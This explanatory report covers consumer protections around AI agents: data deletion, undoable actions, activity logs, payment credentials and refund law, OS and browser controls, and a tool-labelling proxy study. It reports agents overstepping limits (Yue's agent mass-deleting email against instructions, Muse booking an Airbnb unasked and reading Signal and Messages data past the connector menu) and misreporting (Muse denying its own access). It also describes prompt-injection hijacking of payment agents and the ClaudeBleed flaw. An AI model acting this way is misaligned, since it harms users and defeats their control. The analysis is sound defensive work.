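AI assistants now hold this kind of data. ChatGPT can connect to a user's financial accounts, and on 5 November 2026 Anthropic began rolling out a test version of a similar feature for Claude in the United States. According to Digital Watch's *OpenAI tests financial data integration in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT can see balances, transactions, investments and debts, but it can't see full account numbers or control the accounts. A user who disconnects her accounts is therefore concerned less with theft than with what happens to a detailed record of her spending, which can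 end up in several places.

| Copy of the data | What the user has to do |
|---|---|
| Account data synced to ChatGPT | Disconnect the account; OpenAI promises deletion within 30 days |
| "Financial memories" saved for later chats | Delete them on the Finances page |
| Figures that appear in a conversation | Delete the conversation; archiving keeps it |
| Plaid's own copy, if the link runs through Plaid | Delete it through Plaid's portal or send a privacy request |
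| Anything the agent has sent to someone else | Ask the recipient |

Companies may keep some conversations after a user deletes them. OpenAI removes deleted chats from its systems within 30 days unless it has de-identified them or has a legal reason to keep them. Anthropic sets the same period for Claude, with exceptions for legal duties and for enforcing its policies. Users can see that a chat is gone from their list, but they have to trust the company to delete the copy on its servers.

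Similarly, if an agent summarises a medical letter from a user's mailbox, deleting the letter leaves the summary in the chat. Details from the letter may also carry over into Claude's memory for ordinary chats, as what comes up in a task does in Cowork's cloud sessions. Anthropic's *Get started with Claude Cowork* describes a way to run a single task without memory, but the user must choose it before sending the first message and can't change it later. For sensitive material, choosing this option protects the user more than deleting anything afterwards.

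### Which actions can be undone

Yan cites work by Zhang and colleagues that classifies mobile agents' actions by impact and reversibility. Reversibility matters because a single category can include both recoverable and final actions. Yan's "delete something", for example, covers both moving a file to the bin and erasing it, but only erasing it needs an interruption.

| Action | Can the user reverse it? | Most useful protection |
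|---|---|---|
| Saving a draft | Yes | None beyond a record |
| Deleting a file | Yes, if a copy survives | A recoverable copy |
| Sending a message | Rarely, once it has arrived | A preview, then a short delay |
| Publishing a post | Only in part, since others may have copied it | A preview of the text and the audience |
| Making a purchase | Depends on the seller's terms and on refund rights | A preview of the full price and cancellation terms |
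| Disclosing a home address | No | A preview before the address leaves |

Keeping a recoverable copy is the best of these protections wherever possible, because the user doesn't have to do anything until she notices a problem. Previews protect her only if she pays attention, and many of Yan's participants approved permanently deleting an old timesheet. If the assistant had moved the timesheet to a bin instead, those approvals would have done almost no harm.

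Delays work well for messages, because an email service can hold a message for several seconds before sending it. But a ten-second delay doesn't help a user who is asleep. An agent that works overnight could instead save its replies as drafts, which the user can still change or delete in the morning. Once an address has been disclosed, as in Matt Robb's keyboard sale, no later step helps, because the buyer can't be made to forget it.

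Cowork has some of these protections. It asks before permanently deleting a file, even when the user has turned off all other approvals. This safeguard doesn't cover overwriting, which can also destroy a document's contents, so Anthropic's advice to keep backups still matters. Anthropic is also introducing an "Always ask" setting for individual connector tools, which a user could apply to sending email. With this setting, Claude asks before each use of the tool in every approval mode, although it may be able to get the same information through another tool without asking.

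An agent's actions are also harder to reverse when there are many of them. Anyone can restore one archived email, but sorting out several hundred may take an evening. Dataconomy reports that after the deletions, Yue's agent wrote a rule into its own memory against bulk operations without approval. That rule is another instruction, which the agent could also fail to follow. A limit in the email connector, such as a pause after 20 deletions, would work even when the model doesn't follow its instructions.

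### What a useful activity record contains

To repair the effects of an agent's actions, the user has to know what it did. Someone without technical skills needs log entries she can act on, for example: "3 May, 14:02. Moved 40 emails from your inbox to the bin. Allowed by the rule you set on 12 April. Gmail confirmed the move. You can restore them until 2 June." This entry gives the change in ordinary words, the permission that allowed it, and the deadline for reversing it. The confirmation should come from the email service, because an agent may report success when its request has failed.

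The record should also list what the agent read, even where it changed nothing, so that the user knows which data to ask a company to delete. It should also include blocked actions, since repeated blocked attempts to open her bank's website would be a reason to disconnect the agent.

Current products provide parts of this. Muse has its audit trail, and dots have the Activity view. Cowork shows its progress at each step and keeps past runs of scheduled tasks for review, but users can search old cloud sessions only by title. To find which task touched a particular file, they may have to open the sessions one by one. Account owners can stream Cowork events to their own monitoring software, but only on Anthropic's Team and Enterprise plans. Anthropic may also hold evidence that the user lacks. When Claude operates a browser, the automatic check can include the latest screenshot, and Anthropic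 can keep a copy in its record of that check.

Many users will ask the agent what it did. Its answer is easy to read but is weak evidence, because a model composes an explanation afterwards from whatever text it still has and tends to produce something plausible. Software writes a log entry when the action takes place. Dataconomy reports that Yue's agent acknowledged violating her explicit instructions, but this doesn't establish that it knowingly disobeyed. If compaction had removed the instruction, as Yue believes, the agent no longer had it when it began deleting. A log of the text given to the model before each command could settle the question.

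In Michael and Roesner's test, the browser log did not show why Claude's software had skipped approval for the email draft. But what changed and how to reverse it usually matter more to the user than the reason. A user who wants to keep that information needs to save it before erasing data, because deleting a Cowork task immediately removes it from her history, along with the account of what the agent did.

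## Spending limits and refunds when an agent pays

A bank can refuse a payment before the money leaves the account and can sometimes recover the money afterwards. How much this protects the user depends on whether she gives the agent her card details, a single-use credential, or a payment mandate.

### Card details, single-use credentials and mandates

The simplest way to let an agent pay is to give it the card details. TechRadar's *I'm a payments expert* describes early shopping agents that worked this way. The user saved her full card number, expiry date and security code with the AI platform, and the agent entered them in the shop's checkout form. The shop received the details as if a person had typed them and probably didn't know that an agent was involved.

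If a user tells an agent in the chat to spend no more than £80, only the agent and its builder's own checks can enforce that limit. Her bank applies the card's overall credit limit and its fraud checks, and in Britain it may ask her to confirm an online payment, but it has no record of the £80 limit. A hijacked agent could exceed it. If the agent can read the card number, it could also send the number to a stranger, who could keep spending after she had stopped the agent.

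A single-use credential, such as the one-time card from Stripe's Link wallet, avoids this danger. According to Stripe's *Enable agents to spend*, the agent submits a request stating the amount, the seller and the purpose, and the user has 30 minutes to approve it on Link's website or app. Link then issues a credential, by default a virtual card number that works once. If delivery or tax raises the price, the agent has to ask the user to approve the new total. The wallet can also have spending limits per transaction, per day and per 30 days.

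A hijacked agent cannot turn an approved £80 into £800, but it can ask the user to approve the wrong purchase. For an ordinary card form, the agent supplies the seller's name, the web address and the description the user reads before deciding, so it could present a copycat rail site as the real one. This deception is harder at shops that accept some of Stripe's newer payment tokens, because there Link, not the agent, identifies the seller. Hill writes in *Giving agents the ability to pay* that Stripe can also restrict a credential to one merchant. This stops anyone from using the credential elsewhere, but it doesn't help if the user has approved the wrong merchant.

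The bank enforces the spending cap in a payment mandate, so the agent can pay without asking the user each time. A hijacked agent could therefore waste the user's money, up to the cap, without asking.

| Method | Who enforces the user's limit | Could a hijacked agent exceed it? | Main remaining danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card details | The agent and its builder | Yes | Someone else can use the card number |
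| Single-use credential | The wallet provider | Not without a new approval | The user approves a fake shop or a wrong item |
| Payment mandate | The bank | No | Unwanted purchases below the cap |

### Nine pizzas in the regulator's sandbox

In a British trial reported in November 2026, an AI agent bought pizzas from Papa John's and paid from a customer's bank account. The trial was part of a testing programme, or sandbox, run by the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the financial regulator. Lloyds was the bank, and the payment firm TrueLayer provided the technology. The agent used a variable recurring payment, which lets a payment firm take repeated payments of different amounts from an account (Tech.eu, *Papa John’s pizza order first UK cardless payment by AI agent*, 2026).

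The Paypers' *Papa John's, TrueLayer test AI-led Pay by Bank* and TechRadar's *Nine Papa John's pizzas, no credit card* together give the steps:

1. The customer linked a bank account to their Papa John's account and set up a mandate with the bank, choosing the spending limits. They authorised it in the banking app, so the agent never received a password.
2. The customer told the agent about the occasion and their dietary requirements.
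3. The agent suggested an order, and the group confirmed it.
4. The agent requested the payment.
5. The bank checked the amount against a limit per transaction and a limit per month. It would have declined anything above either one.

The customer could cancel the mandate at any time, through Papa John's or in the banking app.

The agent belonged to the shop and sold only its food, so the trial is weak evidence about a personal assistant that buys from many sellers. The customer also confirmed the order, so the trial did not show how well an agent chooses when nobody checks. There is less doubt about the cap, because bank software routinely compares payments with fixed limits.

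TrueLayer calls this the first time an AI agent paid a named UK retailer by bank transfer, though a charity had received such a payment earlier. GoCardless' *Five lessons from testing agentic payments with the FCA* (2026) describes a September test in which an agent set up a recurring donation to Trussell, a network of food banks, and the donor confirmed it in the chat. The test used Direct Debit, a British system in which the payer authorises a business to collect money from her account. The Direct Debit Guarantee entitles her to an immediate refund from her bank if the business or bank makes an error with the payment, such as taking the wrong amount. No one has yet tested whether an agent's misunderstanding counts as such an error.

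### How Muse pays

Media Drum World's *Meta's Muse AI shopper* contrasts the pizza order with Muse, which, according to the Guardian, pays with a customer's bank card. The article correctly warns that a raw card number given to an agent has no built-in spending limit, but Muse doesn't receive raw card details. Meta's *Introducing Muse in the UK* (2026) says that Link generates a "unique, digital version of your card" for agents to use. At some shops Muse can instead check out with Shop Pay, which uses payment details the customer has already saved there.

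Meta's British announcement doesn't specify a spending limit for the digital card. According to Stripe's developer guide, agent payments are available only to US and Canadian customers, so the guide's description of approved amounts may not apply to Muse in Britain.

Muse's clearest protection in Britain is therefore the user's approval. Meta's *Muse Now Available in the UK* (2026) says that every purchase needs approval, even when the user has given Muse standing permission for other tasks. The pizza customer could rely on a spending limit set in advance, whereas a Muse user has to notice each bad purchase. Yan's participants often failed to do this, even with plain descriptions. Having both a limit and an approval step would protect users better. When Stripe launched the wallet, Hill wrote that the company planned to let people set their own spending limits.

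### The largest possible loss

Suppose a user's mandate allows £50 per payment and £150 per calendar month. If a hijacked agent makes *n* payments in a month, the largest possible loss is the smaller of *n* × £50 and £150. Three £50 payments reach the monthly cap, and the bank declines a fourth.

The comparison is with a credit card that has £4,000 of unused credit and no other limit. The invented figures below show the worst case before any refund, assuming the bank's fraud checks stop none of the payments.

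| Situation | Mandate | Uncapped card |
|---|---|---|
| One payment | £50 | £4,000 |
| Twenty payments in one month | £150 | £4,000 |
| Twenty payments on the last day of one month and the first of the next | £300 | £4,000 |
| Separate mandates at four shops, in one month | £600 | £4,000 |

The last two rows show how a cap can allow more spending than it seems to. If a monthly limit resets on the first, an attacker can spend the full amount on the last day of the month and again the next day. If limits are set for individual shops, an attacker can spend up to the limit at each one. A user with several mandates also needs a total limit across all of them, if her bank offers one.

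Keeping a small balance in the linked account is a poor substitute for a spending cap. Stripe's *Consumer Terms of Service* (30 September 2026) allow a merchant to charge another saved payment method if the chosen one fails. Stripe says it identifies the backup before the purchase, and the user can decline it or remove it from their account.

### What a signed mandate can prove

A shop or bank that deals with an agent also needs evidence that the user authorised the purchase. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in September 2025, provides this with digital signatures. The user's device uses a secret key to sign a record of what the user authorised, which AP2 calls a mandate. Others can use a matching public key to check that nobody has altered the mandate since. A mandate does not by itself make a bank enforce a spending cap.

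In the first version of AP2, a user who is present signs a cart mandate, which fixes the items and the price. If she wants the agent to buy something while she is away, she signs an intent mandate, which sets conditions such as the type of product, a maximum price and an expiry date. The card network and the bank receive a third record, which shows that an agent took part and whether the user was present.

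The card networks' programmes for agent payments, Visa Intelligent Commerce and Mastercard Agent Pay, replace the card number with a token. The network can tie this substitute number to a particular agent and restrict its use according to the user's instructions. In March 2026, Mastercard also announced Verifiable Intent, which links the user's instructions to the resulting transaction in a signed record.

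A signature is strong evidence in a dispute about what the text allowed. If the user in Leeds signed a limit of £80 and the agent paid £95, the record supports her. But her signature cannot show that she read or understood the text, or that it expressed what she wanted. A model may have turned "a cheap return on Friday" into an intent mandate that permits a non-refundable ticket from the wrong station, and she may have signed it because the price and date looked right.

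The signature could then count against her. Before the scheme existed, she could have argued about what she had told the agent, but now the shop has a signed text that the ticket satisfies. Who checks each condition also matters, because a bank can easily reject a payment that is too large but usually can't tell whether the ticket was the cheapest or left from the right station.

### Refund rights before agents

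Payment law treats authorised payments very differently from unauthorised ones. An agent's payment can be hard to classify because the user may have authorised the agent but not the purchase. According to GoCardless' *The government has a clear action plan for agentic commerce* (2026), an FCA review found that Britain's current payment rules assume a human approves each transaction.

The main existing protections are:

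| Protection | What it covers | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| UK Payment Services Regulations | Payments the customer did not authorise | She must report them promptly, within 13 months at most; she may bear up to £35, or more if she was grossly negligent |
| Section 75 of the UK Consumer Credit Act | A seller's breach of contract or misrepresentation, for credit card purchases | The item must cost more than £100 and no more than £30,000 |
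| Chargeback | Problems such as non-delivery or goods that differ from their description, for credit and debit cards | Card networks set the rules and deadlines; it is not a statutory right |
| UK right to cancel online purchases | Most goods, for any reason, within 14 days of delivery | It excludes most transport tickets, hotel bookings for fixed dates and fresh food |
| US Electronic Fund Transfer Act | Unauthorised debit card payments and bank transfers | After a lost or stolen card, the consumer's share can rise from $50 to $500 or more if she reports it late |
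| US credit card rules | Unauthorised use, and goods not delivered as agreed | She pays at most $50 for unauthorised use; she has 60 days to dispute a billing error |

### A payment by a fraudster

If a thief copies a user's card number and uses it, the user has not authorised the payments and can normally get her money back in both countries. A bank might argue that she was grossly negligent in giving the number to an agent, but this argument is untested.

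The law is less clear when a prompt injection makes the agent itself pay the fraudster. The user can argue that she never consented to the payment and that a criminal caused it, while the bank can argue that she let the agent pay on her behalf. Under US law, if a consumer lends her debit card to a friend who overspends, the payments count as authorised until she tells the bank that the friend may no longer use it. If a criminal tricks her into handing over the card, official guidance treats the criminal's payments as unauthorised. A hijacked agent resembles both cases, and the law has not settled which one applies.

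The fraudster may also trick the user into approving the payment. British banks must reimburse many victims who are deceived into sending a bank transfer, up to £85,000 per claim. This rule does not cover card payments, so those victims would have to try chargeback or, for credit cards, a Section 75 claim. It is untested whether the rule protects a user whose agent was deceived without her knowledge.

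### A wrong item the user approved

Suppose a user approves her agent's purchase of a £120 keyboard and notices only on delivery that it has a French layout. She authorised the payment, so the rules on unauthorised payments don't help. Section 75 and chargeback depend on what the seller did. If the seller advertised a British layout, the seller broke the contract and she has a good claim. If the seller listed the layout as French and the agent overlooked it, the seller did nothing wrong.

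In the second case, her best protection in Britain is the 14-day right to cancel, which applies even if no one is at fault. It wouldn't cover a rail ticket or the nine pizzas. US federal law gives no general right to return an online purchase, so an American depends largely on the shop's policy.

A buyer with a good claim against the seller may still struggle to get a refund if an agent made the purchase. In *I'm a consumer rights expert*, an article for the British consumer organisation Which?, Downes says it isn't yet known whether Section 75 and chargeback would apply to purchases made within an AI platform. She still recommends paying by credit card where possible.

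Section 75 normally requires a direct connection between the card company, the customer and the seller, and a firm in the middle can break it. Under Stripe's *Consumer Terms of Service* (20 October 2026 edition), Stripe pays the merchant for some agent purchases with a separate payment method. The user then reimburses Stripe and receives none of their own card's offers, benefits or rewards. If the same arrangement applies in Britain, a card company could argue that its customer paid Stripe rather than the shop, so the single-use credential that hides the user's card number could weaken their claim to a refund.

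Payment mandates involve a similar trade-off. The bank reliably enforces a cap, but a payment from a bank account has neither Section 75 protection nor a card network's chargeback. TrueLayer's chief executive said, according to Media Drum World, that existing buyer protection would apply if an agent ordered the wrong product. A buyer who paid from a bank account would mainly rely on her rights against the shop. A capped mandate suits small, regular purchases, but a credit card may still be safer for an expensive item from an unfamiliar seller.

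People who buy through Muse may also have insurance. The Paypers' *Meta launches Muse AI agent with Stripe link checkout* lists cover for lost or damaged items, price drops and returns on eligible purchases. Stripe's *Link Purchase Protections* (2026) limits these benefits to US residents.

### A wrong item bought without asking

A Meta employee said Muse booked a non-refundable Airbnb stay without permission. This is the hardest of the three cases because no fraudster was involved and the seller may have provided exactly what the agent ordered.

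In Britain, the user can argue that she didn't consent to the payment. The bank has to show that the payment was properly authenticated, and its record that someone used her card or login doesn't necessarily prove that she authorised it. Her argument is much weaker under a mandate, because she agreed in advance to payments below the cap. Nobody has tested whether that agreement covers a purchase that ignores her instructions.

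The comparison with the overspending friend applies more directly to an American, since she chose to give the agent access. The US rules also don't cover payments that benefited her, so she could lose her claim if she kept the item. But the rules were written for payments initiated by another person, and it is unclear how they apply to software. The National Law Review calls the question of who is acting when an agent completes a transaction one of the most difficult in this area.

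Stripe's October terms make the user responsible for everything an agent buys through Link, even if she didn't intend the purchase or a hallucination caused it, unless Stripe was at fault. Stripe's cover for unauthorised transactions, which it offers to US consumers, also excludes these purchases. But the terms can't remove her statutory rights against her bank, because US law doesn't let consumers sign away their protection under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act.

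In a YouGov survey of 2,184 UK adults for GoCardless (2026), 44% said the agent's provider should put a payment mistake right, while 22% said the payer should be accountable because they had given permission. Thirty percent said they wouldn't know whether they would get their money back. The Paypers reports that the British government plans to consult on liability for agents' payments, and that the FCA has told firms to consider what liabilities they would take on by accepting such payments.

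Until the law is clearer, a user who finds an unwanted purchase should contact the seller first, because a cancellation or return doesn't depend on whether the agent had authority. She should also disconnect the agent from the wallet and tell her bank that the agent may no longer pay for her. Under the US rule about the overspending friend, that notice makes later payments unauthorised, so she would have a much better argument if the agent paid again.

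## Protection from operating systems, browsers, websites and independent products

Most of the controls described so far come from the agent's builder, and the bank is the main exception. Several other companies can see part of what an agent does and stop it. They include the makers of the operating system, browser and password manager, a security firm whose program sits between the agent and its tools, and the operator of the website that receives the action. Each can act only on what passes through its system, so who can help depends largely on where the agent runs.

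### What a product on the user's own device can see

Suppose the user in Leeds installs a security app on her phone and then asks Muse to buy her rail ticket. Her request goes to Meta's servers over an encrypted connection, and Muse orders the ticket on the rail company's site using a browser on those servers. The phone handles only her messages to Muse, the approval request and the confirmation, all inside Meta's app. The security app can detect that Meta's app is exchanging data with Meta, but it can't read the data. It also can't stop an order she has already approved, even by cutting the phone off from the internet.

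An agent like OpenClaw, which runs on the user's own computer, is much easier to supervise. The operating system handles every file the agent opens, and another program on the same machine can check the agent's requests before they leave the computer.

The user's device can restrict a cloud agent only when the agent collects data on it. Muse's phone and Mac apps do this, and Apple's or Google's software can block that collection.

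| Enforcement point | Agent on the user's device | Agent on its builder's servers |
|---|---|---|
| Operating system | Can block files, other apps and the screen | Can block only what the builder's app does on the device |
| The user's browser | Can limit an extension to certain sites | Has no role, because the agent uses a remote browser |
| Proxy between agent and tools | Can check the tool calls that the user routes through it | Has no role unless the builder connects it |
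| Password manager | Can withhold a login | Can withhold a login, but not end a session that is already open |
| Website or connected service | Can refuse the action if it recognises the agent | The same |

When a cloud agent tries to send an email or buy something, the outside parties that can refuse are therefore the mail service, the shop and the payment firm, and no app the user installs can block the action instead.

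### How Muse read Signal messages

A Reuters report in The Straits Times described an incident that tested an operating system's protection. A Meta employee who used Muse on her own phone was surprised when it reminded her to answer her sister's message on Signal, an encrypted messaging service. She wrote that she had not given Muse access to other apps and did not recall being asked for it. A colleague replied that Muse's default set-up on Android included permission to read push notifications.

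Signal encrypts each message so that only the sender's and recipient's devices can read it. But the recipient's phone decrypts the message to display it, so the notification contains ordinary text that any app with permission to read notifications can read.

Staff at Signal and the AI Now Institute, a research organisation, worked with Reuters to repeat this on several devices. On the Android phone, Muse used its access to notifications. On an Apple laptop, it combined screenshots with the accessibility tools that let people with disabilities operate a computer through other software. In both cases it bypassed Meta's connector menu, where users choose which apps to link. The same requests failed on an iPhone, where apps cannot access each other's data by default.

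Meta's spokesperson, Daniel Roberts, called the examples Reuters had collected "isolated incidents" and said that Muse can reach other apps only through permissions people explicitly grant. Google also said that people have to grant notification access deliberately. Both companies may be right about how the permission works, but the employee's surprise would still be reasonable. Notification access sounds like a way to receive reminders, but it can expose the contents of every app that displays messages. She had chosen not to connect Signal, but that choice was recorded only in Meta's menu. Android checked the broader notification permission, which Muse had, and let the text through.

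The testers asked Muse to read the messages, so their results show that it can read them with this permission, but not how often it does so unasked. On Android, Signal users can block this access by setting Signal to keep names and message text out of notifications. That setting wouldn't stop an agent that takes screenshots.

Signal's president, Meredith Whittaker, wants app developers to have a consistent technical way to mark their apps as off-limits to agents. She also wants AI companies to honour the mark and operating systems to enforce it. Enforcement by the operating system matters most, because a mark that only the AI company checks would be as weak as the connector menu was.

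### The disputed Messages database

A similar case on a Mac is harder to judge because the two sides disagree about what the user allowed. Jason Aten, a columnist at *Inc.* magazine, was trying out Muse in September 2026 when it suggested an article on a subject he had just discussed with his podcast co-host in Apple's Messages app. Tom's Hardware's *Meta's Muse AI agent accused of accessing sensitive user data* reports that Muse said its Mac app could read incoming notifications and denied having his chat history. Aten then found that Muse was copying the Mac's Messages database, up to row 187,462, so its account of its own access was at best incomplete.

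An app should be able to open that database only if the user has turned on Full Disk Access, a permission that lets software such as a backup program read all the data on a Mac. Aten says he had not turned it on. Meta's Andy Stone replied that Muse can read messages only if the user has enabled both Full Disk Access and Muse's Messages connector, according to The Straits Times' *Apple says it will flag AI requests for Mac data*. Tom's Hardware could not establish how Muse got access to the database.

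Even if Meta is right, its two switches do not give equal protection, because Apple's software enforces Full Disk Access while Meta's enforces the connector. A user who allows Full Disk Access and refuses the connector has asked for an agent that can read her files but not her messages. Her Mac will let Muse open both, so only Meta's code keeps Muse from reading the messages. If Aten is right, Muse reached the messages by a route that neither switch controls, and a user would have no setting to turn off.

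Builders have a reason to ask for the broad permission, because it lets an agent do more. Engadget's *Apple sounds the alarm on AI agents and 'Full Disk Access'* reports that the desktop versions of OpenClaw, dots and Muse often encourage users to grant it, and that some people keep a separate computer for their agents as a precaution. Aten's Mac mini was such a computer, but it evidently still held his messages. A separate machine therefore protects little unless users also keep their usual accounts off it.

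Apple's warning about Full Disk Access, which Engadget quotes, also mentions the other people in a conversation. Aten's co-host had no setting that could have kept his half of the chat from Muse.

### New controls from Apple and Google

On 2 October 2026, Apple promised that users would be able to grant full access only through "very explicit user action". The details followed in a test version of its Mac operating system, macOS 27.3, with a public release expected in December. International Business Times Australia's *Apple Tightens Mac Security in macOS 27.3 to Rein In AI Agents* describes the changes:

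- The previous version has a single setting that lets an app send email, edit contacts, record the screen, monitor the keyboard and control other apps. Apple is splitting it in two, with one part for assistive technology and one for automation.
- Under the automation setting, the user chooses which apps an agent may reach, for example Mail but not Messages.
- She can make an app ask each time it needs access.
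- An indicator in the menu bar shows when one app is controlling another.
- Full Disk Access remains, with a clearer warning and a suggestion to share particular folders instead.

Letting users choose which apps an agent may control is the most valuable of these protections, because Apple enforces the choice. An agent allowed to control only Mail cannot control Messages, whatever its model infers about the user's wishes. Reuters reported that Apple's update effectively closed the Mac route its testers had used. Asking the user each time protects less, for the same reasons that other approval requests offer limited protection.

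Full Disk Access can still override the finer choice, because it covers the stored messages. Apps that already have Full Disk Access will keep it after the update, so someone who set up an agent in September and clicked through the old warning has to find the setting and withdraw the permission herself.

Google's published plans focus more on showing what an agent does. In May 2026 it announced Android Halo, an indicator at the top of the screen that appears while an agent is working, and an activity record in the phone's privacy settings. Android Authority's *Android Halo is Google's new way to keep AI agents from feeling sneaky* reports that the record will list which assistants were active in the past 24 hours and which apps they used. In August, *Android 17 QPR2 Beta 4 puts AI agents under supervision* (Mehta and AssembleDebug, 2026) reported a new section for agents in a test version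 of Android. The section should cover agents from other companies as well as Google's.

Such a record helps a user notice a problem but doesn't prevent one, and 24 hours is short for an agent that works for weeks. A list of the apps an agent used might also omit Signal if the agent read a Signal message from the notifications without opening Signal.

Google may also add a stronger step, a PIN check before a trusted app can see and operate other apps while the phone is locked. Digital Trends' *Android's most powerful app permission* describes unfinished code for this check. The user could later withdraw that ability and keep the app's other functions. The feature was inactive, and Google may change it. After the Reuters tests, Google said only that it was considering ways to give people more control over what they authorise.

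Google and Apple both have commercial interests here. Google sells its own agent, Gemini Spark, which Halo will support first. The Geek's *ИИ получит больше власти в Android*, from a Russian technology site, reports that Google has also created a special Android permission that lets agents call defined functions inside apps, and that so far only Google's own software can use it. Defined functions are easier to check than taps on a screen, so Google's agent could become safer than its rivals partly because they have to use a cruder method. Apple is in a similar position when it decides what competing assistants may do on its devices.

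### Browsers and extension stores

A browser can limit an agent that runs inside it as an extension. Chrome lets users restrict an extension to sites they name, or run it only when they click on it. This setting could partly make up for the missing "block" option in Anthropic's extension. However, agent extensions may use Chrome's debugging functions, which give them more access than ordinary extensions have. A separate browser profile where the user never logs in to a bank is safer, because it has no banking session for the agent to use.

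Extension stores check software before users install it. Reviewers can read an extension's code and compare the permissions it requests with its stated purpose, so they may catch known malware or a calculator that requests access to every page. They are much less likely to catch a danger that arises only when two extensions run together, particularly when the malicious one requests no permissions. For example, *Top 6 Claude in Chrome Security Risks to Model* (Borah, 2026) reports that ClaudeBleed, a flaw disclosed in May 2026 and since fixed, let another Chrome extension that had requested no permissions give commands to Claude.

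Store review also has trouble assessing the agent itself. Much of an agent's behaviour comes from a model on the builder's servers, which the builder can replace without submitting a new version of the extension.

When the same company makes both the browser and the agent, the browser is no longer an independent check on the agent. A proposed class action over Perplexity's Comet browser, filed on 27 November 2026, illustrates this concern. According to International Business Times UK's *Perplexity Sued for Allegedly Tracking Users' Website Visits*, two Californians allege that Comet kept sending Perplexity the full address of each page they visited after they had switched off its access to their browsing history, even when they had not opened the assistant. A page's address can contain search terms, so it may reveal far more than the name of the site. No court has ruled on the claims, and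 Perplexity had not filed a response by 30 November.

### A proxy that applies the user's rules

A proxy is a program that intercepts each request an agent sends to its tools and decides whether to pass it on. Besides the study described earlier, Yan built a working proxy for tools that use MCP. The design is useful for a consumer product because the person who owns the rules doesn't have to be a customer of whoever enforces them.

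The proxy works in four steps:

1. When the agent looks up which tools are available, the proxy sees the same list, with each tool's name, description and required inputs.
2. A language model, Claude Sonnet 5, labels each tool by its consequences. The labels record what the tool does (such as read, delete, send or spend), whether it handles sensitive data, and whether it affects other people, money or the physical world. The proxy stores them.
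3. The user sets rules for consequences, for example "never spend money" or "ask before deleting".
4. When the agent calls a tool, the proxy finds the rules that match the labels and lets the call through, asks the user or blocks it. If several rules match, the strictest applies. If no rule matches or the model was unsure, the proxy asks.

This way, the user doesn't have to learn the names of hundreds of tools. A rule against spending money would apply to both a shop's "create_order" and a travel site's "confirm_booking", whereas Progent's rules refer to particular tools and their inputs.

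To test the labels, Yan collected 538 tools and had three people independently label 120 of them, including many that were ambiguous or could do serious harm. Yan used 20 of these to improve the model's instructions and kept the other 100 for testing. The model's full set of action labels exactly matched the human labels for 69.0% of the test tools, and it got the main action right for 90.0%. Missing labels matter because a rule against sending messages would not stop a tool that both reads and sends them if the model had labelled it only as reading.

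Yan then simulated a "never" rule for each type of action. The proxy failed to block 14% of the tools it should have blocked and wrongly blocked 4% of the others. When it referred uncertain cases to the user, the share of prohibited tools that could run unchecked fell to 11%, but needless interruptions rose to 7%. Most of the mistakes remained because the model was confident in them and so didn't refer them to the user.

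A 14% miss rate is too high for a rule called "never". If a user has five tools that can send messages, and the proxy misses each with an independent probability of 14%, the chance that at least one escapes her rule is

1 − 0.86<sup>5</sup> ≈ 53%.

The figure is probably lower for everyday tools, since Yan deliberately chose difficult ones. But the proxy stores its labels, so a mislabelled tool can break the rule every time the agent uses it. An agent looking for a workaround after a refusal might well find that tool.

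Stored labels also make the problem easier to fix. A company selling such a proxy could have people check the labels of the most popular tools once and send the corrections to every customer. The model would then label only rare or new tools, and the proxy could ask about those by default. This would also make the labels more consistent. When Yan had the model label ten difficult tools ten times each, five got different action labels from one run to the next.

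The supplier writes the description that the model reads, so a malicious supplier could also describe a tool that sends data as one that only looks things up. Yan did not test this and concludes that the labelling is not reliable enough to be a security boundary by itself.

Even with perfect labels, the proxy would not have solved Matt Robb's problem. It labels each tool and doesn't inspect individual messages, so he would have had to approve "Yes, it's still available" as well as a message containing his home address. The proxy also can't help with an agent that clicks on web pages, where the same click can open a photo or place an order, or with Muse's work on Meta's servers. It best suits people who host their own agents, but the prototype connects to only one tool server at a time and still requires someone who can set up a Python program.

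### Password managers and security products

A password manager can protect the user when an agent logs in to a site. If it puts the password directly in the login form, the agent never needs to read the password and cannot pass it to a stranger. The manager also compares the site's address with the one it has saved, so it would not offer the rail company's password on a copycat site, even though the copy might fool both the agent and its reviewer. This check gives no protection if the fake site lets customers pay without an account.

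1Password announced a login feature for AI agents, called Secure Agentic Autofill, in October 2025. According to the company, the agent requests a login, the user approves it on her own device, and 1Password sends the password to the agent's browser without showing it to the model. The feature started with Browserbase, which runs remote browsers for developers, so ordinary consumers were not the first to benefit. 1Password cannot monitor what the agent does after it logs in.

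In early 2026, Gen Digital, the company behind Norton and Avast, released a free scanner for "skills", the add-on instructions that people install in agents such as OpenClaw. The scanner checks a skill before the user installs it and, like a store's review, can warn her if it is harmful. But it isn't running later, when the agent may act on a harmless-looking skill in an unexpected way.

These are the vendors' accounts of how their products should work. Yan's results for an unfinished prototype are in some ways more useful to a buyer, because they include the share of dangerous tools the prototype missed, the share of harmless ones it blocked, and a warning about what Yan did not test. Buyers should look for the same three things when choosing a paid product. A claim to have blocked millions of threats includes none of them, since it leaves out the threats that got through.

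A product that supervises an agent may need access to the same private material as the agent. Yan's proxy labels tools by reading only their descriptions, so it can work without sending the user's emails to another company. A more capable product that searched outgoing messages for the user's address would have to read those messages, ideally on the user's own device so that a second company doesn't gain access to their email.

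Security firms also gain when customers feel unsafe. Borah, for example, works for Akto, which sells protection for AI agents to large companies. This is a reason to give more weight to flaws that others have reproduced than to a vendor's general account of the danger, though it doesn't make the warning about ClaudeBleed wrong. The price is hard to justify for a subscriber who uses only a cloud assistant, because most of what she wants to supervise happens where the product can't monitor it.

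### Websites that refuse agents

A website receives every action an agent takes there, whether the agent runs on a phone or in a data centre, and can refuse it. Amazon blocked Meta's Muse assistant on 20 September 2026, after Meta declined its request to remove Amazon's shop from Muse. *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* (Bishop, 2026) first reported that customers who sent Muse to the shop were seeing a notice that an unauthorised agent violated the conditions they had agreed to.

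Amazon's stated reasons concerned its customers' safety. It said that Muse does not identify itself while browsing and appears to capture and store login details, and that Meta had never told it that Muse would visit. Meta had said at the launch that Muse uses passwords without seeing them. Both claims about passwords can be true, since Meta can store a password securely on its servers and keep it from the model. A customer may still reasonably object to the storage, even though she chose it.

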